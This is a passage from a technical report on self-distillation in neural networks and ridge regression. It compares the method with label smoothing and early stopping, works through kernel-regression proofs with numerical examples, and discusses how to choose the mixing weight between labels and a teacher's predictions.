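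"Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing" tests whether the example-specific part of the targets matters. It compares image classifiers trained with label smoothing and with self-distillation on three datasets, adjusting the teacher's temperature so that the average target for the true class was about 0.85 in both cases. Self-distillation was more accurate every time. Since the average softness was the same, the gain must come from how the softness varies between examples or between wrong classes. The paper's method, Beta smoothing, varies only the amount of smoothing per example and gives all wrong classes equal shares. It beat label smoothing in all but one of the comparisons.

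Tang and colleagues separated the same two ingredients with their 20-layer student on CIFAR-100:

| Training target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hard labels | 72.5% |
| Label smoothing | 73.9% |
| Teacher's similarities between classes only | 74.3% |
| Teacher's probability for the true class only, the rest spread evenly | 75.1% |
| The teacher's full prediction | 75.9% |

Varying the amount of smoothing per example gave about three quarters of the full gain. However, the teachers in both studies were fully trained, and a previous-epoch teacher has a different pattern of confidence.

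Sultan (2023) disputes the comparison with label smoothing in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*. Label smoothing always pushes predictions towards less confidence, because the uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy. Distillation may do the reverse when the teacher has lower entropy than the student. Sultan trained small language models on four text classification tasks. Label smoothing raised the average entropy of the predictions by a factor of three to six, while self-distillation lowered it on three of the four tasks.

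This does not contradict the algebra. A target that mixes the label with a teacher's prediction is never sharper than the label, but these models trained for at most ten epochs and may have stopped well short of their targets. Sultan also chose the learning rate and number of epochs separately for each method, which could explain part of the difference. Sultan objects to equating distillation with uniform smoothing, and treats smoothing that depends on the example as a different claim, because the teacher then adds information about the task.

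### Why the softness can fade

Under label smoothing, the target stays the same throughout training, so with α = 0.1 and 100 classes, the loss is always lowest at an error probability of 0.099. The PS-KD target changes as the network trains, and two short derivations, neither of them from the PS-KD paper, show what this can lead to.

Suppose first that the network fits its targets exactly in every epoch, so that p_t = (1 − α_t) y + α_t p_{t−1}. Subtracting y from both sides gives

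p_t − y = α_t (p_{t−1} − y), and therefore γ_t = α_t γ_{t−1}

Each epoch multiplies the error probability by α_t, which is below one. At a constant α of 0.8, an error probability of 0.5 falls to about 0.05 in ten epochs and below 0.01 in twenty. On the linear schedule, α is a little above one half at epoch 200, and the same error probability falls to about 0.001 in the next ten epochs. All wrong classes lose probability in the same proportion, so the information about similar classes shrinks too, and the target returns to the hard label.

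Now suppose instead that the predictions have settled, so that p_t = p_{t−1} = p. The gradient is then (1 − α)(p − y), the hard-label gradient scaled down, as when a network is its own teacher. By itself it still leads towards the hard label, but weight decay has not become any weaker. Write θ for the weights, g for the gradient of the hard-label loss with respect to them and λ for the strength of weight decay. The network stops changing when

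(1 − α) g + λθ = 0, which is the same as g + λ/(1 − α) · θ = 0

A settled network under PS-KD is therefore equivalent to one trained on hard labels with 1/(1 − α) times the weight decay. The same factor appears in proofs about self-distillation in kernel regression. At α = 0.8, the weight decay of 0.0005 that Kim and colleagues used for most of their CIFAR-100 networks would act like 0.0025.

Real training only approximates this. The weight α keeps rising until the last epoch, and random crops keep the student's and teacher's predictions from agreeing exactly. Many image networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. The size of the weights before such a layer does not affect the output, so weight decay on them mostly changes the size of each training step relative to the size of the weights.

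Most training runs lie between the two cases. As a rough model, suppose that each epoch closes a fraction f of the gap between the prediction and its target. Then

γ_t = (1 − f(1 − α)) γ_{t−1}

With f = 0.05 and a constant α of 0.8, the error probability falls by 1% an epoch, and 61% of its initial value remains after 50 epochs. On hard labels it falls by 5% an epoch, and 8% remains. In this model, the softness lasts to the end of the run only because the run is short.

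Experiments with wrong labels show a similar decline. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 after randomising 40% of the labels. They added a pull towards a running average of the network's past predictions, which has the same form as the teacher's term in PS-KD. They gave the pull a weight of λ and the label term a weight of 1, so α = λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, or α = 0.5, the network memorised the wrong labels much as it did without the pull. With larger values, the network first overfitted its own early predictions, right or wrong, and eventually memorised the wrong labels too. When they trained on the labels alone and only tracked the running average, its accuracy also fell eventually as it took in the wrong labels. A previous-epoch teacher depends less on early predictions than a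 running average does, so it would probably lose what the network learned early at least as quickly.

They instead added the term log(1 − Σ_k p_k q_k) to the loss, where q is the running average. Its gradient does not vanish when the network's prediction matches its target. If p and q are both (0.9, 0.1), the gradient of the teacher's term in PS-KD is zero, whereas the gradient of the new term on the first logit is −0.4, which raises that logit further. The new term resists wrong labels by making the network more confident in its early predictions, whereas smoothing makes it less confident.

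## Proofs in kernel regression that self-distillation strengthens regularisation

Most proofs about self-distillation concern kernel regression, a simpler model than a deep network, because there is a formula for the function it computes after training. Deep networks have no such formula, and the gradient of the loss describes only a single update.

### How a ridge penalty shrinks a fit

Kernel regression predicts a number for a new input by comparing that input with every training input. A function k(x, x′), the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are, and the prediction is a weighted sum of similarities:

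f(x) = Σ_i a_i k(x, x_i)

Training chooses the weights a_i. To classify with this model, one treats each class as a separate regression with targets 1 and 0.

The model has as many weights as training examples, so it can usually reproduce every label exactly, including the wrong ones. Kernel ridge regression avoids this by minimising the squared errors plus λ times a measure of the function's size. For many kernels, this measure is large when the function bends sharply, so a larger λ gives a smoother function.

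The solution is easiest to understand as a sum of components. Each component is a pattern of values over the training examples, and any set of labels is a sum of such patterns. A pattern has a strength d_j, which is an eigenvalue of the table of similarities between training inputs. Strong patterns give similar inputs similar values, and weak patterns jump up and down between neighbours. The fitted values contain the same components as the labels, each multiplied by

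d_j / (d_j + λ)

At λ = 0.1, the fit keeps 0.91 of a component with strength 1 and 0.50 of a component with strength 0.1. Label noise spreads over all components, while the signal is usually concentrated in the strong ones, so shrinking the weak components removes more noise than signal. If the weak components do carry signal, shrinking them makes the fit worse.

### Retraining on the teacher's predictions alone

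Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, fit a model to the labels, then repeatedly fit a new model to the previous one's predictions on the training inputs, without using the labels again. This corresponds to α = 1 in this report's notation. Each round shrinks what the previous round left, so the shrinkage factors multiply. With a constant penalty of 0.1, four rounds keep 0.91⁴ = 0.68 of the strong component and 0.50⁴ = 0.06 of the weak one.

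Mobahi and colleagues let the penalty change from round to round. They choose the smoothest function whose mean squared error on the current targets is at most a tolerance ε, and this choice fixes the penalty. Since the targets shrink while ε stays the same, the penalty keeps rising. For illustration, take two training examples whose labels contain both components at size 1, and set ε = 0.01:

| Round | Penalty | Left of the strong component | Left of the weak component |
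|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 13 | – | 0 | 0 |

By round 13, the mean square of the targets is below ε, so the zero function meets the tolerance. No function is smoother, so the fit becomes zero in that round and stays zero in every later one.

Mobahi and colleagues guarantee a minimum number of rounds before the collapse:

(r − 1)/κ, where r = √(mean square of the labels / ε) and κ = d_max/d_min

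In the example r and κ are both 10, so the formula guarantees only 0.9 of a round without collapse. A shorter argument, which is not in the paper, gives a stronger guarantee. Each round's mean squared error on its own targets is exactly ε, so the root mean square of the targets falls by at most √ε per round. The fit therefore cannot collapse in the first r − 1 rounds, whatever κ is, which means nine rounds in the example.

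They also prove that weak components vanish first. Up to the guaranteed number of rounds, the ratio of what remains of a strong component to what remains of a weak one has a lower bound that grows geometrically. They describe this as a limit on the number of basis functions the solution can use. A finished chain of rounds is also equivalent to a single ridge fit with a different kernel whose weak components are even weaker, so they could apply existing bounds on the error for new inputs.

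A tighter tolerance allows more rounds before the collapse, and by the end of the guaranteed rounds the weak components have shrunk further relative to the strong ones. At ε = 0, however, self-distillation has no effect, because the first model reproduces the labels and the second trains on the same labels. In this setting, a teacher is therefore useful only because it does not fit its targets perfectly.

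### Why this is not early stopping

Mobahi and colleagues argue that self-distillation is not just early stopping with more computation, although both leave a model with a looser fit to the labels. Early stopping means ending training before the model has fitted its targets as closely as it could. They model it as a single fit with a larger tolerance, which is the same as a larger penalty.

Raising the penalty λ separates the components only up to a limit. As λ grows, d_j/(d_j + λ) approaches d_j/λ, so the ratio between two components never exceeds the ratio of their strengths, which is 10 for components of strength 1 and 0.1. Four rounds at λ = 0.1 keep 0.683 of the strong component and 0.0625 of the weak one, a ratio of about 10.9, which no single ridge fit on this kernel can reach. A single fit that keeps the same 0.68 of the strong component needs λ = 0.46 and keeps 0.18 of the weak one,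 compared with 0.06 after four rounds.

Their analysis does not cover the more familiar kind of early stopping, running fewer steps of gradient descent, but the same limit applies to it in kernel regression. After s steps of size η from zero, the model has fitted a share 1 − (1 − η d_j)^s of each component. As long as η d_j is at most 1, this share grows more slowly than d_j, so the ratio again cannot exceed 10.

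### A noisy curve and two image networks

As a first check, Mobahi and colleagues took 11 evenly spaced points from one period of a sine wave and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the wave's amplitude. They fitted a curve to these points with a penalty on its second derivative. The fit improved over the first rounds of self-distillation, then became too flat, and collapsed after four rounds.

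They then trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for more than ten rounds, using a squared loss on the predicted probabilities and repeating each chain ten times. Test accuracy rose and then fell, while accuracy on the original training labels declined. The pattern was similar with cross-entropy, which the proofs do not cover, and with VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 using the squared loss.

They also tested early stopping. For each round they recorded the loss on the original training labels, then trained new networks from scratch and stopped them at the same loss. Test accuracy differed between the two groups, so training loss alone does not explain the effect of self-distillation.

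In kernel regression, every round of self-distillation moves the fit further from the original labels, so the training loss on them can only rise. In one departure from the theory, the networks' loss on those labels fell for the first few rounds before it rose. Each round also trains a network again from a fresh start, which introduces chance and unfinished optimisation that the kernel model does not include.

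The networks were also weak by the standards of the field. According to *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, accuracy in the Mobahi experiments rose from 80.5% to 81.3% on CIFAR-10, whereas its own 18-layer network reached 95.6% before any distillation. It then ran three rounds of distillation on that network, with equal weight on the label and the teacher:

| CIFAR-10, 18-layer network | Teacher | First student | Second student | Third student |
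|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 95.57% | 95.84% | 95.60% | 95.59% |
| Cutout and AutoAugment | 97.15% | 97.40% | 97.36% | 97.38% |

The first student improved on its teacher in both cases. Later students lost nearly all of the gain in one case and kept it in the other, with standard deviations of up to 0.17 points over three runs. Neither case shows a long decline, but three rounds may be too few to show one, and the training targets still included the labels.

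### Keeping the labels in the mix

The proofs so far leave out the label, which PS-KD always keeps. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance*, include it. They hold the ridge penalty λ constant and train each round on the target (1 − α) y + α f_{t−1}, where y is the label and f_{t−1} is the previous round's fit. With a squared loss, as with cross-entropy at temperature 1, this is equivalent to using separate loss terms for the label and the teacher.

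Write a_j = d_j/(d_j + λ) for the share of component j that a single fit keeps, and b_t for the share left after round t. Then

b_t = a_j [(1 − α) + α b_{t−1}], with b_0 = 1

The bracket is the share of the component in the mixed target, and the fit multiplies it by a_j. At α = 1 the shares multiply as before, so b_t = a_j^t. At any smaller α, the label restores part of the component in every round. The shares still fall from round to round, but they cannot fall to zero. Setting b_t = b_{t−1} gives the limit:

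b_∞ = (1 − α) a_j / (1 − α a_j) = d_j / (d_j + λ/(1 − α))

This is the factor for a single ridge fit with penalty λ/(1 − α). Endless rounds of self-distillation with a constant mixing weight therefore give exactly the function that one ordinary fit with a larger penalty would give, on new inputs as well as on the training data. At α = 0.75 the penalty is four times as large:

| Training, with λ = 0.1 | Left of the strong component (1) | Left of the weak component (0.1) | Ratio |
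|---|---|---|---|
| One fit | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| Four rounds, α = 1 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 10.9 |
| Four rounds, α = 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 3.6 |
| Endless rounds, α = 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 3.6 |
| Endless rounds, α = 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by α a_j, which is 0.68 for the strong component and 0.375 for the weak one, so most of the change happens within a few rounds. Borup and Andersen usually needed fewer than ten rounds.

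The labels also weaken the preference for strong components. The ratio between strong and weak components grows in every round without labels, but Borup and Andersen show that it may stop growing or even fall with them. In the example at α = 0.75, the ratio peaks at about 3.67 in rounds five and six and then gradually falls to 3.57.

If the penalty is set by a tolerance ε on the error, as in the Mobahi analysis, the fit can still collapse when the labels stay in the mix. It does not collapse if the mean square of the labels is above ε/(1 − α), which is 4ε at α = 0.75.

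Borup and Andersen trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with the squared loss for 75 epochs a round, using teacher shares from 0.1 to 1. With a share of 0.6 or more, accuracy generally fell from round to round. With smaller shares it generally rose, and 0.3 to 0.5 worked best. They also derive a formula for the best weight in each round. The PS-KD schedule on CIFAR-100 ends at 0.8, a share that generally reduced accuracy in their experiments, but its average over the run is 0.4, which is within their best range. This may be a coincidence, because PS-KD uses a different loss and a different kind of teacher.

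If endless rounds only amount to a larger penalty, any further benefit of self-distillation must come from a finite number of rounds or from settings that vary between them. *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) proves such a benefit for linear regression on data in which a few directions stand out from the rest. A suitable number of rounds, each with its own penalty, shrinks the components in the best possible way. A single ridge fit does not achieve this, nor does a chain of rounds that share one penalty, and using fewer rounds is generally not enough. However, the optimal chain requires negative penalties in every round but one. A negative penalty enlarges components instead of shrinking them, which ordinary weight decay does not do.

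### From rounds to epochs

A round trains a new model to its optimum, whereas a PS-KD epoch starts from the teacher's own weights and makes one pass over the data. A short calculation, which is not in either paper, shows what survives this change. Train the kernel model by gradient descent, and suppose that in one epoch component j covers a fraction g_j of the distance to its optimum for the current target. The fitted share after epoch t is then

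b_t = (1 − g_j) b_{t−1} + g_j a_j [(1 − α) + α b_{t−1}]

When g_j = 1, this is the Borup and Andersen recursion. For any smaller g_j, the share settles at the same value, d_j/(d_j + λ/(1 − α)). The limit therefore also holds for a previous-epoch teacher with a constant α. It agrees with the earlier result that a settled network under PS-KD behaves as if its weight decay were multiplied by 1/(1 − α).

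Rounds and epochs approach the limit from opposite directions. Rounds start with the complete labels, b_0 = 1, and each round removes part of them, so more rounds mean more regularisation. Epochs start with an untrained model that has fitted nothing, b_0 = 0, and each epoch adds to the fit, so regularisation weakens as training continues. The fall in accuracy after many rounds is therefore weak evidence about what happens if PS-KD trains for longer.

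Without a ridge penalty, a_j = 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier rough model of PS-KD, in which the teacher only slows the fit to the labels. If the teacher's weight rises linearly to 0.8 over 300 epochs, the label's average weight is 0.6, so a slowly learned component gets about as far as it would in 180 epochs on hard labels. This amounts to early stopping, and the ratio between the two components stays below 10. In this model, a previous-epoch teacher lacks the effect that distinguishes repeated rounds of self-distillation from early stopping.

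The proofs also assume a squared loss, which limits how far they apply to neural networks. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* points out that neither set of proofs applies directly to classifiers trained with cross-entropy, and in the kernel model the outputs are plain numbers rather than softmax probabilities.

The proofs also assume a kernel that never changes. Kernel regression is connected to neural networks through the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by how similarly the network's output responds to small changes in its weights. In a very wide network the weights barely move during training, so this kernel stays almost constant and gradient descent on the squared loss amounts to kernel regression. Ordinary networks change their internal features as they learn, and a teacher might influence which features the student learns. A model with a constant kernel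 cannot represent this influence. Borup and Andersen call their account of the link informal and hope that others will make it rigorous for distillation.

### Theories of a teacher inside one run

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?*, start from gradient descent in such wide networks. Each step multiplies the remaining error in component j by 1 − η d_j, so the network learns strong components first and label noise, which is mostly in the weak ones, later. A large network trained to the end reproduces the hard labels, so as a teacher it provides no information beyond them. On this view, a teacher is informative because its training stopped before that point. This agrees with the result that repeated rounds do nothing at ε = 0. Like Mobahi and colleagues, Dong and colleagues conclude that distillation can also do more than early stopping.

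A test of the idea used a 28-layer teacher trained on CIFAR-100 for between 40 and 200 epochs. The teacher did not overfit, but the 80-epoch version produced the best student, a 5-layer network.

They then took the teacher from the same training run as the student. At each step, the target mixes the label with the network's current prediction, whose weight rises to 1. An unchanged prediction would only scale down the hard-label gradient, so they sharpen the prediction first. With two classes labelled +1 and −1 and a fraction ρ of wrong labels, they multiply the output by 4/(1 − 2ρ) and cap it at ±1. At ρ = 0.2, an output of 0.10 becomes 0.67, and any output above 0.15 becomes +1.

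Their theorem concerns a wide two-layer network with a squared loss. It assumes that the data form tight clusters, that every point in a cluster has the same true class, and that fewer than half of the labels in each cluster are wrong. If the teacher's share rises slowly enough, the outputs on the training data converge to the true labels without early stopping. In the proof, the network first learns the majority class of each cluster, which is the correct one, while the labels still dominate. The sharpened predictions then push every output towards ±1.

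The theorem requires the teacher's weight to start low. At ρ = 0.2, it may be at most 0.094 when the first stage ends, and for some data the bound is lower. Of these proofs, this comes closest to justifying the rising weight in PS-KD, but the condition is only sufficient, so the proof does not show that a larger early weight would fail. Two differences from PS-KD also matter to the proof. The method eventually removes the label from the target, and its predictions become sharper instead of staying soft.

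In their experiments, Dong and colleagues set the teacher's share in proportion to the network's accuracy on the current batch. On CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise, the network reached 90.8% accuracy after 600 epochs, against 87.6% for the best of four other methods. Liu and colleagues pulled their network towards its past predictions without sharpening them, and found that it eventually memorised the wrong labels. This suggests that sharpening matters, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

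Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, analyse teachers during fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model continues training on a narrower task. Their subject is CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and they replace its encoders with linear maps to make the mathematics tractable. They first take the pretrained model as a teacher that never changes. In the directions that the new data cover, the student then ends up at

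α · (pretrained weights) + (1 − α) · (best weights for the task)

so the teacher leaves a permanent mark. A running average of the student's recent weights does not. As training converges, the average catches up with the student, the gap between them closes and the pull disappears. This matches the earlier result for PS-KD, where the teacher's term vanishes once the predictions settle.

One remedy is a teacher that averages over the whole run and gives extra weight to its beginning and end. A proof shows that the teacher's pull on the student then lasts through a run of finite length, and that the student still approaches the best weights for the task. Updating this teacher every 2,500 steps, about once an epoch, instead of every step lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 82.8% to 81.4%. Average accuracy on five altered or harder test sets hardly changed (64.1% and 64.0%), and the calibration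 error on them fell from 0.073 to 0.068. An older teacher regularised more strongly here, but this teacher started from a good pretrained model, whereas the first teachers in PS-KD have had little training.

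## Proofs about the best mixing weight

Proofs for ridge regression show that, when the teacher is fully trained, the mixing weight that minimises the student's error depends on how well the ridge penalty λ suits the data. This weight often lies outside the range from 0 to 1.

### Less noise, more bias

In *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, Das and Sanghavi (2023) assume that each label y is a linear function of the input plus random noise with variance v. The teacher is a ridge regression fit to these labels. The student uses the same ridge penalty and trains on (1 − α) y + α f, where f is the teacher's prediction.

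The fit splits into components, as in kernel regression. Component j has strength d_j and a true coefficient θ_j, and the teacher keeps the share a_j = d_j/(d_j + λ) of it. The student keeps

s_j = a_j [1 − α(1 − a_j)]

and the component adds this much to the expected squared error of the coefficients:

(1 − s_j)² θ_j² + s_j² v/d_j

The first term is the squared bias, which arises because the student shrinks the true signal too. The second is the variance, which comes from label noise that ends up in the fit. Raising α from 0 to 1 lowers every share, so the bias grows and the variance falls. For one component with d, θ and λ all equal to 1 and v = 3, the squared bias rises from 0.25 to 0.56 and the variance falls from 0.75 to 0.19, so the total error drops from 1.00 to 0.75.

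The error is a quadratic function of α, so its minimum has a formula:

α* = Σ_j a_j (1 − a_j)² (v/λ − θ_j²) / Σ_j a_j² (1 − a_j)² (v/d_j + θ_j²)

The denominator is always positive. In the numerator, a component raises the best weight if v > λθ_j², which means the penalty is too small given that component's signal and noise. The best weight therefore rises with the noise.

With enough label noise, the best mixing weight α exceeds 1, and the label's share 1 − α becomes negative. Das and Sanghavi call this anti-learning. It can help because the teacher's predictions still contain some of the label noise, and subtracting a little of the label removes more of it. Das and Sanghavi recommend trying weights above 1 when labels are very noisy, and found that such weights also worked better with cross-entropy on several image datasets with corrupted labels.

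### A line between two models

*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) drops the assumption that the data follow a linear rule with noise. Its formula holds for any given training set, even if the new examples come from a different distribution.

It rests on the fact that a ridge fit is linear in its targets, so a fit to a mixture of two targets is the same mixture of the two separate fits. Let g be the purely distilled copy, a ridge model with the same penalty that trains on the teacher's predictions alone. The student is then

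(1 − α) f + α g

As α changes, the student moves along the straight line through the teacher and the copy. It equals the teacher at α = 0 and the copy at α = 1, and values of α outside this range put it beyond one of them.

Three averages over new examples determine the best point on the line:

- R is the average of (y − f)², the teacher's risk.
- C is the average of (y − f)(y − g), which is large when the two models make similar errors.
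- D is the average of (f − g)², the squared distance between their predictions.

The student's risk is R − 2α(R − C) + α²D. The lowest point of this curve is at

α* = (R − C)/D

where the risk is R − (R − C)²/D. The numerator R − C equals the average of (y − f)(g − f), so α* is simply the slope in a regression of the teacher's errors on the difference between copy and teacher. If the true values tend to lie on the copy's side of the teacher's predictions, the slope is positive. If they tend to lie on the other side, the student should move away from the copy, and the best weight is negative.

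In ridge regression the direction has a further meaning, because

g − f = λ · ∂f/∂λ

A small step towards the copy therefore changes the model in the same way as a small increase in the penalty. At α = 0.1, the student is close to a ridge fit with penalty 1.1λ. Substituting this into the formula gives

α* = −(λ/2) · R′(λ)/D

where R′(λ) is the slope of the teacher's risk as the penalty changes. If the penalty is too small, a larger one would reduce the risk, so the slope is negative and the best weight positive. If the penalty is too large, the best weight is negative. The best student beats its teacher at every λ where the slope is not zero. At a stationary point, such as the λ that minimises the teacher's risk, the best weight is 0 and the student is the teacher.

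This guarantee covers only the best weight. If the penalty is too large, R − C is negative and every positive α makes the student worse than its teacher, so no weight in the usual range of 0 to 1 gives any improvement.

### One component at four noise levels

Take the single component from before, with strength, signal and penalty all equal to 1. The teacher keeps half of the label's component, and so does any student, whatever its target. The formula reduces to

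α* = 2(v − 1)/(v + 1)

The share of the label that gives the smallest error is 1/(1 + v). Since the student halves its target, the target must be twice that share:

| Noise variance v | Best share to keep | Best weight α* | Target, as a multiple of the label | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.33 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
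| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 0.83 |

At v = 0.5 the teacher shrinks the label too much, to half its value. A mixing weight of −0.67 corrects this by multiplying the label by 1.67 and subtracting 0.67 times the teacher's prediction. The target is then 1.33 times the label, and the student halves it to the best value, 0.67 times the label.

At v = 1 the penalty is already right and needs no correction. At v = 3 the teacher shrinks too little, but a second halving gives exactly the right amount, so the student should ignore the labels. At v = 5 two halvings still leave too much noise. The target must be a third of the label, which is less than the teacher's prediction of half the label, so the label's weight must be negative. As the noise grows without limit, α* approaches 2, where the target and the student's prediction are both zero.

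The student in each row is identical to a single ridge fit with λ = v. With one component, self-distillation with the best weight only corrects for a badly chosen penalty, so choosing the penalty well would give the same benefit.

### Estimating the weight

R, C and D are averages over new examples, whereas errors on the training examples are too small because the model has already fitted them. Dang and colleagues correct for this with generalised cross-validation, a standard method for ridge regression. It divides each training error by 1 − k/n, where n is the number of examples and k is the effective number of parameters. For the teacher, k is the sum of the shares a_j, and for the copy it is the sum of a_j². With 100 examples and k = 20, a training error of 0.8 is corrected to 1.0.

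Averaging the squares and products of the corrected errors gives estimates of R, C and D, and a ratio built from them estimates the best weight. This requires fitting only the teacher and the copy, with no held-out data or grid of candidate weights. The estimate provably converges to the best weight as the numbers of examples and input features grow in proportion. On regression datasets, and on CIFAR images represented by a pretrained network's features, the estimated risk closely followed the risk on test data. When the teacher's penalty was too large, the estimated weight was correctly negative.

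Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, choose α with a validation set instead. Since the risk is a parabola in α, the errors of three students are enough to locate its minimum. In the example with v = 3, students with weights −1, 0 and 1 have errors of 1.75, 1.00 and 0.75, and the parabola through these points is lowest at α = 1.

The best weight is still (R − C)/D when the original training data are no longer available. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) trains a student on the teacher's predictions for new, unlabelled inputs, then mixes the student's predictions with the teacher's. D can be estimated from unlabelled inputs, but R − C depends on true labels, so estimating the weight requires a small labelled set. With the best weight, the mixture beats the teacher for almost every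 pair of penalties, though more unlabelled data does not always help. The paper also proves that mixing can beat both models in logistic regression, which has two classes and a cross-entropy loss.

### Borup and Andersen's test on a deep network

Borup and Andersen found the regression slope earlier, for a chain of rounds. In round t, let g_t be the model that trains only on the previous round's predictions and f_1 the first model, which trained on the labels. Converted to the teacher's share, their best weight is

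α_t* = Σ (g_t − f_1)(y − f_1) / Σ (g_t − f_1)²

where the sums run over a validation set. They then applied the same formula in their ResNet-50 experiment. Each round takes two training runs, one on the previous round's predictions alone to compute the weight, and one with that weight. A grid of ten weights takes ten runs per round.

Over five distillation steps and four random seeds, the estimate was about 0.4 at every step, in the middle of the range that worked best on the grid. The accuracy was comparable to that of the best fixed weight.

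This result is useful because the formula is not guaranteed to apply to a network, since a network trained on mixed targets is not a mixture of two other networks. However, the test favoured the formula. It used the squared loss, as the theory does, and it used the same 10,000 test images to compute the weights and to measure accuracy. One number per step can hardly overfit 10,000 images, but the accuracies are still slightly optimistic for both the grid and the estimate.

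### When the student beats a well-chosen penalty

With more than one component, a single penalty may not suit all of them. Take components of strength 1 and 0.1, with true coefficients of 1 and 0, and noise variance 0.25. The best shares are 0.8 of the strong component and none of the weak one, which contains only noise. A ridge fit cannot come close to both, since a single penalty separates components only up to a limit. The table gives the best penalty for each kind of fit:

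| Fit | Penalty λ | Share of the strong component | Share of the weak component | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.289 |
| Student, α = 1 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.244 |
| Student, α = 2.65 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.200 |

The last student reaches the best possible error because it has two settings, λ and α, for two components. It combines a very small penalty with a very large weight, and neither would be sensible alone.

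Das and Sanghavi prove that a gain of this kind exists when the true signal is larger in the stronger components, as it is here. They also prove that for some problems the best student never beats the best ridge fit, however noisy the labels are. Dang and colleagues give a more general test, which compares D with the curvature of the teacher's risk at its best penalty. On real data, the test predicted a gain for blog comments and air quality, and none for crime rates or CIFAR-10 features. The measured risks matched all four predictions.

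Even where self-distillation cannot beat a well-chosen penalty, it can correct a poorly chosen one very well. In one idealised case, all features are equally strong, there are five examples per feature, and the signal is twice as strong as the noise. A student whose teacher has almost no penalty comes within 0.01% of the best achievable risk. This is useful when the penalty is hard to tune, but a practitioner who can tune it has less to gain.

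### A separate weight for each round

Each further round adds a weight, which gives more control over the components. Pareek and colleagues keep the original labels in the target and choose the weights of all rounds together to minimise the final model's error. If the data have r components with different strengths, r rounds with a suitable penalty are enough to rescale each component by its own best amount, so no method that only rescales the components can achieve a lower error.

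When the true signal lies in a single component, the error of any ridge fit can be about r times the error after r rounds of self-distillation, because ridge picks up noise from all the other components. Pareek and colleagues also prove that the error after one round can exceed the error after r rounds by a factor proportional to r. But that factor is about r/517, so the bound guarantees a gap only when there are more than about 517 components.

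Self-distillation does not improve on ridge regression if all components have the same strength, or if the signal is spread equally over components of different strengths. When strengths are nearly equal, the distillation rounds can barely separate the components, and the best weights become very large.

Two rounds helped on two of three real regression datasets. The test error on air quality data was 2.01 for the best ridge fit, 1.99 after one round and 1.06 after two. The weights in the two rounds were −0.9 and −16.2, and the penalty was ten times the best penalty for ridge alone. The procedure thus shrank the fit far too much and then scaled the useful parts back up. Such extreme weights also magnify any error in estimating them.

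Choosing the weights one round at a time works less reliably. Dang and colleagues compare two kinds of chain. In a recursive chain, each round's mixed targets replace the labels in the next round. A weight of 0 then reproduces the previous model, so the best weight can never make the result worse. An anchored chain returns to the original labels every round, as PS-KD does every epoch. A weight of 0 then reproduces the first model rather than the previous one, and the second round can be worse than the first even with its best weight. Pareek and colleagues avoid this problem in an anchored chain by optimising all the weights together.

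*Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* lets the penalty change between rounds as well as the mixing weight. Its optimal chain needs exactly as many rounds as there are directions that stand out in the data, and it strictly outperforms gradient descent stopped after any number of steps. If no direction stands out, ridge is already optimal. For data with a more general structure, the error approaches the optimum as the number of rounds grows. The paper also uses generalised cross-validation to choose the weights and penalties from the data.

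| Result | What varies by round | What the student's target contains |
|---|---|---|
| Borup and Andersen | Weight, chosen one round at a time | Original labels and previous predictions |
| Dang and colleagues, recursive chain | Weight, chosen one round at a time | Previous targets and previous predictions |
| Pareek and colleagues | Weight, all rounds chosen together | Original labels and previous predictions |
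| *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* | Weight and penalty, all rounds chosen together | Original labels and previous predictions |

In the published examples, the best weights don't rise from round to round. In Borup and Andersen's small curve-fitting example, the weights are practically equal from the third round on, and their estimates for ResNet-50 were also flat. On two of the three datasets of Pareek and colleagues, the second weight was far below the first, and on the other it was about the same.

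### Classification with wrong labels

The results for classification mostly concern students trained without the labels (α = 1). Das and Sanghavi prove one such result for logistic regression with two classes. They assume that any two training examples of the same class are equally similar, examples of different classes have zero similarity, and a fraction p of the labels are wrong. For one choice of similarity and penalty, if p is between 37.5% and 46.1%, the teacher misclassifies exactly the examples with wrong labels and the student classifies every example correctly.

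The teacher partly memorises each wrong label, but its prediction is less extreme than the label. When the student trains on these milder targets, what it learns from the rest of the class outweighs the remaining error. Training this way also lowers the student's confidence on correctly labelled examples. The student improves on the teacher only for an intermediate number of wrong labels, because with fewer the teacher is already perfect and with too many the student fails as well.

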